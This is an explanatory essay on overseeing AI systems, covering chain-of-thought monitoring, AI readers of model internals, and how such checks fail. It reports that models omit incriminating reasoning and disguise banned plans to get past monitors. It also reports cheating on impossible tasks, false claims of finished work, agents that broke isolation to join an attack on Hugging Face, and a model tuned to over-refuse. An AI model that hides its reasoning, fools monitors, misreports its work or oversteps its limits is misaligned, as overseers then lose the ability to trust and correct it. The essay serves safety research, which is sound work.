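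Suppose a network has 100 layers, and each layer can carry out one step of a calculation. The network may do many calculations in parallel, but it can do at most 100 steps in sequence without writing anything down. A problem with 500 steps, each needing the result of the one before, would force it to use its chain of thought as working memory and write to it at least four times. In practice it would have to write much more, because a single token carries very little information.

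A model's written reasoning may not be readable, since the model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do, because they first learned from human text. It would be more awkward if the model wrote down only the innocent part of its reasoning. Deciding to steal, for example, may take a single step, which the model could leave out even if planning the theft takes hundreds.

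### What has to stay true

This kind of monitoring is most useful if the most dangerous acts need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do, especially acts such as sabotage that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they call this an open question, and it will become more pressing as people routinely trust AI systems with important work, because serious harm may then take little reasoning. For example, an agent that already has access to a company's database can delete it with one command.

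The reasoning also has to stay readable, and several ordinary engineering decisions could make it less so. Developers might reward short reasoning to save money, and lose steps that a monitor needs. They might scale up training that rewards only correct answers, which in earlier research made models drift away from legible English. They might adopt designs that let a model do more of its thinking in activations before it has to write. Showing the reasoning to users could also cause problems, because a company might then train it to look respectable.

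Chain-of-thought monitoring also requires the model to keep reasoning openly when it knows it is being monitored. Korbak and colleagues expected that more advanced models might stop doing so. They also warned that a chain of thought with no sign of misbehavior is weak evidence of safety if the model could do the task without writing out its reasoning.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a developer basing one on reading a model's chain of thought also has to find out what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and show that this isn't enough to cause a catastrophe.

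### Measuring how much a monitor can tell

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using an AI model to score reasoning on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They first checked the method on reasoning they had deliberately damaged, then applied it to several leading models of the time, whose reasoning scored well on difficult benchmarks. They caution that these scores don't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

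Many monitors can work without a complete record of a model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the reasoning. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. These properties include whether a hint changed the model's answer, which theorem it used on a maths problem and whether it cheated on a coding task.

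In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheats and clears 80% of honest attempts scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every cheat but clears no honest attempts, so it scores zero.

These scores can mislead, as OpenAI found with a test for sandbagging. Monitorability seemed to fall late in one model's training, as if the model had started to hide what it was doing. The researchers had run the model on each problem 30 times with a hint and 30 times without, and kept the problems where the hint seemed to make a difference. But a hint with no effect will seem to have one about half the time by chance. Late in training, most of the monitor's apparent misses were cases with no sandbagging to find.

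The researchers corrected this by using 60% of the runs to choose the problems and the rest to measure the monitor. So few problems then qualified that the late scores were too unreliable to report.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used Sol as the monitor, so they measure how well an older, less capable model can monitor a newer one.

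Sol was generally a more effective monitor when chains of thought were longer, and it did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions. At most lengths, it was less effective with Astra's reasoning than with reasoning Sol had written, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI says most of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter chains of thought that leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing.

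Reasoning length doesn't fully explain why Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's in two tests, one of destructive actions and one of how a patient's opinion influences medical answers. The medical answers shifted in response to a change the researchers had made, but the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason for them. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to state that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described its workaround as a normal way of organising code. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

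The comparison also mixes two possible causes of the fall. Sol is as capable as the system it monitors when it reads Sol, but less capable when it reads Astra, so it may miss evidence that a stronger monitor would find. Astra may also write down less of the evidence, and a stronger monitor couldn't recover what Astra never wrote. Running the same tests with monitors of several strengths would help to separate the two causes.

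The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested Astra, and its results point the same way as OpenAI's.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about how to reason, in chains of thought of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about how to reason (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

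The first two rows show how well the models can control their chain of thought. The instructions were harmless, such as writing only in lowercase. OpenAI treats good control as a warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, scored only 1.7% on OpenAI's measure. In one example, the researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer.

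The third row is more worrying because it bears directly on the argument that models must write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. If the figure is right, Astra can solve problems without written reasoning that are more than eight times as long as those Sol could. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. It also found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. AISI had hoped to rely on summaries of the reasoning in its cyber tests, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated attacks.

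Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need little reasoning.

In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this inference. He imagines a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook. He can't write down the plot, but the notebook still helps him because he can write down the train timetable. Similarly, a harmful task may require a lot of written reasoning, none of which has to look harmful. How much this matters depends on how often the incriminating part of a plan is short enough to leave unwritten.

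People also disagree about why monitorability fell, and the cause determines whether developers can do anything about it. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper who now works at OpenAI, attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to training on the chain of thought or to changes in the model's design. Mowshowitz calls that extremely bad news if true, since later models would presumably be even harder to monitor. But he doubts that intelligence explains the whole drop. Given Astra's general abilities, he would have expected AISI's figure for unwritten maths to reach five to nine minutes, not 31. Astra also makes some use of recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model think more before it writes, although OpenAI believes this has done minimal damage to monitorability so far.

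Lower monitorability also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Astra may misbehave less, or the monitor may detect less of what it does. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of its actions. Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that don't depend on the chain of thought. The company also says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

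### A penalty for saying so

The obvious response to a model that writes "Let's hack" is to penalise it for doing so. Suppose a model can earn a reward of 1 by cheating on a task but only 0.6 on average by working honestly. The developer adds a monitor and deducts 1 from the reward whenever the monitor flags the model's reasoning.

| What the model does | Reward for the task | How often the monitor flags it | Average reward after the penalty |
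|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | Never | 0.6 |
| Cheats and says so | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 5% | 0.95 |

Before the penalty, the model received the same reward for cheating whether or not it said it was cheating. Afterwards, cheating without saying so earns the most reward, so training pushes the model towards it. The model still cheats, but the flags almost disappear, and a developer who looked only at the flags would think the problem was solved.

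Fixing the task so that cheating gets no reward would make honest work the most rewarded option without penalising any reasoning. But if the developer finds such faults with a monitor and retrains after each one, this still puts some pressure on the model, as repeated auditing does. Training on answers alone can also create pressure, because much of the same network produces both the answers and the reasoning. Teaching a model to give respectable answers may therefore make its reasoning more respectable too. Detectors that read a model's internals can also become less reliable when developers train against them.

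Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong pressure directly on the chain of thought, which in practice means keeping it from the AI graders that score a model's work during training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses cases in which graders did see the reasoning of recent OpenAI models. The company presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

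Korbak and colleagues think that some forms of training on the reasoning might make models substantially safer, a benefit that developers could miss by leaving the reasoning alone. They think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in safety.

Developers may also be able to train models for monitorability. Ordinary training shapes the chain of thought to help the model reach a good answer, and any use to a monitor is a by-product. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to make the reasoning include more of the information that bears on the output. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade. It substantially restored monitorability in models the researchers had deliberately degraded, including some trained against a monitor. In undamaged models, it helped both monitors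 and activation probes predict behaviour on three safety benchmarks. If it works on a model like Astra, the decline may be partly reversible.

### How far behind a monitor can be

A monitor that learns little from the reasoning has to judge the actions, where its lower ability is likely to count for more. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They give each player an Elo rating, as chess federations do. If *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

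*p* = 1 / (1 + 10ᵈ), where *d* = (*H* − *G*) / 400

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard 400 points behind has *d* = 1, so it wins one contest in 11, or about 9%.

Those odds improve quickly if the Guard gets several chances. A plot might take ten steps, for example, or ten monitors might each examine it. If each chance is independent, the probability that all ten fail is (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, so the probability of catching the plot is about 61%. (Ten monitors would also raise more false alarms.)

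It is a strong assumption that monitors fail independently. Suppose one plot in ten is clumsy enough that each monitor has a 91% chance of catching it, and the other nine depend on a concept that none of the monitors has. A single monitor catches about 9% of all plots. Ten monitors together catch nearly all the clumsy ones, but that is still only about 10% of the total, and a hundred monitors would also catch about 10%. Adding monitors makes up for occasional misses but not for a concept they all lack, and ten copies of the same model are likely to lack the same concepts.

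If one miss is enough to cause a disaster, the overseer has to win every contest. A Guard that is 400 Elo points ahead wins 91% of contests, but it would win ten in a row only 39% of the time.

The ratings in the formula measure skill at one particular task. To relate this skill, *E*, to a model's general ability, *g*, Engels and colleagues use two ReLU functions:

*E* = *E*₁ + α[ReLU(*g* − *g*₁) − ReLU(*g* − *g*₂)]

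A model with general ability below *g*₁ is too weak to play properly, and its skill stays at *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill rises by α points for each point of general ability. Above *g*₂, extra ability makes no difference, just as two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses. An overseer would do best to choose tasks where Guards have a head start and gain more from extra ability than Houdinis do.

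Engels and colleagues measured this with language models in four games, using a public chatbot ranking as the measure of general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | The Guard's task | What happens as models become more capable | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a sixth who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
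| Debate | A judge picks the right side after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level | 9.4% |

The last figure is close to the 9% in the earlier example only by coincidence, because the gap here is in general ability, not skill at the game. The debate result is worse than it looks, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

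The code game gives some reason for optimism. More capable models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, but their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. The Guards checked the code without seeing its comments or the reasoning of the model that wrote it.

The estimates assume that overseers can work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Suppose a task favours the Guard by 400 points when the players are equally capable, skill rises one point for each point of general ability, and the Houdini is 800 points more capable. A single Guard would be 400 points behind and win 9% of the time. With four stages of 200 points, each Guard would be 200 points ahead and win 76% of the time, so all four would win about 33% of the time. But if the task favours neither side, adding stages lowers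 the chance of success. A single Guard facing a 400-point gap would win 9% of the time, while two Guards facing 200-point gaps would each win 24% of the time and both win about 6% of the time.

These figures are more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting real failures. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and a model that misbehaves without being told to may act differently. A chatbot ranking is also a rough measure of general ability. In practice, the stages may affect one another, because a model that evaded one check would then carry out the next.

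### Ten messages a minute

The Elo model assumes that the Guard takes part in every contest. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied what the agents had written. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

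Much of the agents' reasoning was easy to follow. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and others recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and then joined it. The quantity was the difficulty, because the agents posted roughly ten messages or files a minute, day and night. Someone who read one a minute would have needed 146 eight-hour days to read them all.

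METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Even with around $400,000 worth of computing credits, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. They did this work after the attack, so it doesn't show whether a monitor watching at the time would have raised the alarm. A live monitor would need only one clear message to justify stopping the agents, whereas METR was trying to reconstruct everything that had happened.

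## Having AI systems do the reading

METR's investigators had more transcripts than they could read, so they handed much of the reading to AI agents. Researchers who study activations have far more material to examine, and automation is their main way of handling it.

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to look at the passages that activate one unit, guess what the unit means and test the guess. The table shows how long it would take to label every unit once, at 2,000 working hours a year. The last column is for 150 people working only on this, which is more people than Eric Ho at Goodfire guesses are in the whole field.

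| What there is to label | How many | One person | 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 26 years | 2 months |
| Features Anthropic found in a medium-sized model | 30 million | 2,500 years | 17 years |
| Concepts that a small model may contain | 1 billion | 83,000 years | 560 years |

Agents change this calculation mainly because they are cheap. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour and estimated that one AI research agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. At those rates, labelling 30 million features at ten minutes each would cost $750 million with people and $20 million with agents. A leading AI company could afford to spend $20 million on this for every major model.

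Goodfire also argues that automated tools can keep up with the systems they read. An advance that makes the next model harder to read also improves the AI system that reads it, while human researchers work at about the same speed as before.

Labelling each feature separately misses combinations of features. Thirty million features make about 450 trillion pairs, and a dangerous plan might depend on two features that are harmless on their own. Nobody would check every pair, since the weights show that the features in most pairs barely affect each other, but a person or an AI system still has to choose which pairs to examine.

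### Guess, predict, score

OpenAI's 2023 method scores an explanation of a unit by how well a second model can use it to predict the unit's activity. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Here is an invented example of a unit that responds to rivers and boats, with two competing explanations of it.

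| | She | rowed | to | the | muddy | bank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | |
| Predicted from "rivers and boats" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "the word *bank*" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.83 |

The second explanation is wrong, yet it passes the 0.8 threshold that OpenAI highlighted. Adding the sentence "He robbed the bank", on which the unit does not activate, lowers the second explanation's score over both sentences to 0.49, because that explanation predicts a 10 for "bank". The first explanation still scores 0.99. The result depends heavily on who chooses the test sentences, and a reader that picks easy ones can get a high score for its own explanation without intending to deceive.

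GPT-4 followed a fixed procedure to write its explanations in 2023, but an agent can do more of what a researcher does. It can write the sentence about the robbery, try another explanation if its first guess fails, and then switch the unit off to check what changes. Cammarata relied on AI tools for his much more optimistic figures on GPT-2 XL, which other researchers have not yet confirmed.

Agents look less impressive when their findings can be checked against a known answer. In the auditing games, they often missed the planted problem. They were using tools that people had built, so the games didn't test whether agents could do the research that produces better tools. The best evidence on that comes from alignment research more broadly.

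### Ten faults and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could invent ways of training other models out of bad behaviour. They chose ten faults in the target models: giving in to a user's mistaken belief, obeying harmful requests that used a jailbreak, following instructions planted in a document, taking power they didn't need, lying under pressure, making claims their source didn't support, letting a person's demographic group influence what they wrote, exposing private information, exploiting loopholes in a task, and hiding their uncertainty.

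Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result and posted the score where all five agents could see it. The agents knew which benchmarks determined their scores but never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark secret for each fault.

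A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. A model that rises from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of its gap. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This made it hard to score well by tuning a model to one benchmark.

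According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also outperformed the original model on all ten secret benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea on all seven. Running five agents for that long cost about $128 at $4 an hour each, not counting the computers that trained the models, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

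The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents repeatedly revised theirs. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for the human researchers, but that 20% is the average of six people's proposals. The best human proposal was much closer to the agents' best method, which Anthropic describes as 20% better.

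This imbalance does less to explain the finding that human guidance made no difference. The researchers gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and those runs did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

The version of this study on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized", from the other version's title, describes the work better than "reliably" does. People had already named and built tests for every fault in the study, and Chen and colleagues say that agents have no benchmark to improve against when a fault is too new or too rare. They also didn't test whether the gains last through long further training on other tasks, and they checked for damage to only three general abilities.

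A second experiment shows how much the outcome depends on what people think to measure. Twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of safety problem at once. The highest score was 48, more than double the eventual winner's 21.6, but the model that earned it had also become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers rejected it because they had set a limit on such refusals in advance. Without this limit, the agents would have delivered a less useful model with an excellent safety score. Of the 73 submissions the researchers rejected in that run, 69 broke the limit.

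### How much the agents looked inside

Agents used the models' internals to build some of these fixes. About 24% of the 1,601 methods involved steering. On jailbreaks, for example, some methods edited the activation direction associated with refusing a request.

Steering was most popular in the work on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user. In one run, 74% of the methods used it. They typically pushed the model's activations away from a sycophantic direction, collected the resulting answers, and trained the unsteered model towards them. Chen and colleagues tested what each ingredient added. New training data alone closed at most 4.5% of the gap. Allowing the model to learn from its own full range of predictions raised that to 18.7%, and lifting all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. They attribute the last increase mainly to steering, though they ran each version only once.

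However, the study scored only the models' behaviour. Benchmarks graded their answers, and Petri, the automated testing program, graded their conversations. Nobody needed to establish what the sycophantic direction meant, or whether a model that stopped being sycophantic had lost the tendency or only learned when to suppress it. The study is good evidence that agents can use internal readings to change behaviour, but weak evidence that they can tell people what a model is thinking.

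### Who checks the reader?

An overseer who has an AI system do the reading must decide whether to believe its reports. If the reader is as capable as the system it reads, the overseer's reasons for doubting that system also apply to the reader. Using a weaker reader brings back the original capability gap, and a monitor less capable than the system it monitors is likely to fail.

Chen and colleagues faced this problem in their experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that approved each method and the reviewer that looked for cheating afterwards. The reviewer confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a banned plan so that the monitor would approve it. One planned to copy the format of a forbidden benchmark and wrote, "I can defend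 it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these eight attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. The reviewer could catch them because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic cautions that future models might not do so. The count also leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 failed to recognise in itself.

People can check a random sample of the reader's work to estimate its overall error rate, but they could easily miss errors in the few labels that matter most. Suppose a reader labels 30 million features and a person checks 400 of them at random. At ten minutes each, this takes about 67 hours and gives the overall error rate to within about five percentage points. If only ten labels matter, because they belong to the features involved in some hidden plan, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 1 in 7,500, so the reader could get all ten wrong and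 still pass the check.

An overseer can do better by measuring which features affect whether the system does something dangerous, such as deleting a file or concealing an error, and studying those features closely. She would be choosing them by their measured effects, so a misleading label couldn't exclude a feature, but this method only covers the dangers she thinks of.

Checking an AI reader by reading its reasoning is difficult. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which earlier step in a model's written reasoning had influenced a later one. They determined the correct answers by changing the text and observing the effect. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where people mostly agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. Someone checking how an AI reader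 reached its conclusion needs to trace influence in this way, though a monitor looking for an admission of cheating does not.

### Mistakes without sabotage

An AI reader could protect the system it was reading by deliberately mislabelling a few features. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that AI agents could lead people to release a dangerous model even if the agents are honest.

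Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement tends to err in the same direction. One such task is deciding how far a probe's result on one model applies to the next. If people train agents by rewarding work that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, which reviewers haven't learned to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see it.

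Some present-day failures are much cruder. The same paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. People catch these failures easily because they know the tasks are impossible. The worry is that models will do the same in work where nobody knows the answer.

A safety judgement can be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming but rest on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that the model is honest, and each paper's result is twice as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds of honesty by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming. If the ten papers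 in effect report one piece of evidence ten times, the odds only double, leaving a 33% chance that it is scheming.

Human research has the same weakness, but agents that share weights and training data make it worse. They also produce so many papers that people will have trouble finding what the papers have in common. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, and abandoned it after experiments contradicted it. But developers may not get the chance to correct an overconfident safety judgement if the model does serious harm once they release it.

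Bowkis and colleagues show a way automated research can fail, but they don't measure how common such errors are. Their paper does give reason to think automation can be unsafe even when the agents aren't plotting anything.

### A chain of small steps

One response to the trust problem is to check models in stages, as in the Elo model of oversight, so that each model checks one only slightly more capable than itself. People would check the first model themselves.

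There is some early evidence that a single link in such a chain can work. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general index of capability, and the early Opus scored 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had found some 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the researchers already had good tests for the ten faults and could check the result themselves, and a chain would lose that help as it moved up to more capable systems.

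In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better at this than human researchers, but people had chosen how to measure success. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent such measures themselves eventually, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

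A chain of models, in which each helps people judge the next, is also less reliable than any of its links, and one failure can lead to another. If people trust a bad model, they will use it to help judge its successor, and then use that successor to help judge the model after it. The first model matters most, and it is the only one people can inspect without relying on an AI system's report.

### Readers with different training

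Overseers could also use AI readers from different companies, with different designs and training data, and look into every disagreement between them. This is the closest an AI reader can come to Skaer's second microscope. But most language models learn from much the same human text, often with similar training afterwards, so they may share blind spots that comparing them would not reveal.

Researchers can measure how often AI readers miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Suppose two readers each miss 10% of the hidden errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss about 1% of the errors. If they both miss 8%, the second reader adds little. A developer could run this test before adding a second reader, though it would only cover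 the kinds of errors people know how to hide.

### Results that stand without the reader

The most promising reply is to ask AI readers for claims that people can check themselves. If an agent reports that a feature makes the model flatter its user, a person can suppress the feature and see whether the flattery stops. The person doesn't need to know how the agent found the feature or be able to follow its reasoning. Similarly, when Anthropic traced Claude's Russian answers to mistranslated training data, anyone could check the claim by looking at the data.

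*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) points out that doctors can already use a treatment that has succeeded in clinical trials before anyone knows why it works, provided they label it as not yet understood. It recommends treating AI findings the same way, with each paper stating whether any human can explain the result. It also predicts that people will understand a smaller share of verified findings if AI produces findings faster than people can absorb them.

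The comparison with clinical trials works well when an AI reader proposes a repair to a model, but poorly when it judges whether the model is safe. Developers can count how often a repaired model flatters people, just as a trial counts how many patients recover. But they can't safely put a powerful system in charge of something vital and count how often it acts against them. A person can test in an afternoon whether a particular feature causes flattery, but has no such test for the claim that nothing in the model is dangerous. An overseer who accepts that claim from an AI reader has to trust the AI reader.

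An overseer might ask the AI reader for a full explanation. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) claims to prove that no explanation can be both short and completely faithful when a system performs well in a complex enough environment. If the proof holds, even a very capable AI reader has to leave something out or write more than people can take in. Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that explanations made by AI may exceed what humans can check.

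AI readers are still useful despite these limits, because overseers can accept an incomplete explanation if they can test the parts they rely on. But the limits mean that automation solves the scale problem more fully for finding faults than for ruling them out. When a thousand agents search for faults, the search succeeds if just one of them finds a fault that can be checked, and false alarms take time to investigate but don't reduce safety.

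Automated researchers might also change the tools themselves. Neel Nanda doubts that interpretability as people now practise it will ever be highly reliable, but he says he can't predict what large numbers of automated researchers would achieve. If they invented a better tool, people could test it on models with planted problems before relying on it, even if nobody understood how the AI systems had come up with it.

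## Measuring whether the tools are gaining or losing ground

Automated researchers might invent better interpretability tools, but the models will be improving at the same time. To find out whether the tools are keeping pace, researchers need to measure both the tools and the models over time. Barez and colleagues warn that the interpretability gap may widen as models grow. Checking this requires measuring the gap repeatedly, using the same method.

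### Three years of tools on three years of models

Suppose researchers plant the same set of problems in each year's leading model and record what share of them each year's tools can find. The figures in this table are invented.

| | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 tools | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 2025 tools | 75% | 55% | 35% |
| 2026 tools | 85% | 70% | 50% |

Each year the tools find more of the problems in any given model. But the share they find in that year's new model falls from 60% to 55% to 50%, so the overseers are losing ground. A company could truthfully announce that its tools now find 85% of the problems in a model where they once found 60%. That would do little to reassure someone deciding whether to release the 2026 model, in which the same tools miss half of the problems.

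In these figures, the tools lose 20 percentage points with each new model and regain 15 with each year of work on them. They would break even if a new model arrived every 16 months instead of every 12, so developers can also help the tools keep pace by slowing model development. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. At 15 points a year, the tools would gain less than two points in six weeks. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, which may help more than the delay.

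Filling in a real version of the table would be difficult. A sparse autoencoder trained on the 2024 model doesn't work on the 2026 one, so "2024 tools" would have to mean the 2024 method, retrained on the newer model with a fixed budget. If AI agents operate the tools, researchers also need to record which agents they used, because some of the gain may come from the agents. Small changes are also hard to detect. AuditBench has 14 problems, but telling a true rate of 55% from one of 50% would take roughly 1,600 independent problems in each model, or fewer if both models contain the same problems.

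### Where the real results fit

Most of the encouraging results come from trying newer tools on the same model. Cammarata's higher figure for GPT-2 XL, which Hindustan Times reported, is an example. GPT-2 XL has not changed, while the AI systems helping to read it have become far more capable than it is. The result is evidence that the tools and those AI systems have improved, but overseers of a leading model have to read a model that is more capable than the systems helping them.

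In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to increasingly large models from GPT-4's family. The larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy.

| Result | Model | Tool | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata could interpret more neurons in GPT-2 XL | Same | Newer, with an easier pass mark | Tools or readers improved |
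| Agents found a planted aim in 12–15% of runs, up from less than 3% | Same | Newer | Tools improved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than itself | Newer | Same | Models became harder to read |
| Larger models needed larger autoencoders | Larger | Same method | Models became harder to read |

None of these results compares how well each year's tools work on that year's models, and developers don't seem to have published such a comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close by building natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The autoencoders' descriptions became more informative during training on all three. But the model with the planted aim was a version of Haiku 3.5, the oldest of the three. Planting the same aim in the other two and repeating the audit would show how well one method works as models improve.

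For Opus 4.6, the tool revealed more than people could read in the transcripts. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the measured rate of test recognition was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model hardly ever mentioned being tested in most of them. But nobody knows the true rate, so the share of cases the tool found is also unknown.

### Counting the loss in training compute

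Gao and colleagues proposed a measure that could in principle track interpretability tools across many models. Researchers replace the activations at one layer of a model with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, then measure how much the model's loss (its error in predicting text) rises.

The older way to report the result compares this rise with the damage from setting the activations to zero. If the normal loss is *L*, the loss with the reconstruction is *L*₁ and the loss with zeros is *L*₀, then

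share of loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*₁) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Suppose the model's normal loss is 2, and it rises to 2.18 when the activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction and to 12 when they are replaced with zeros. The autoencoder then scores 98.2%, but even a poor reconstruction can score high on this measure because setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly.

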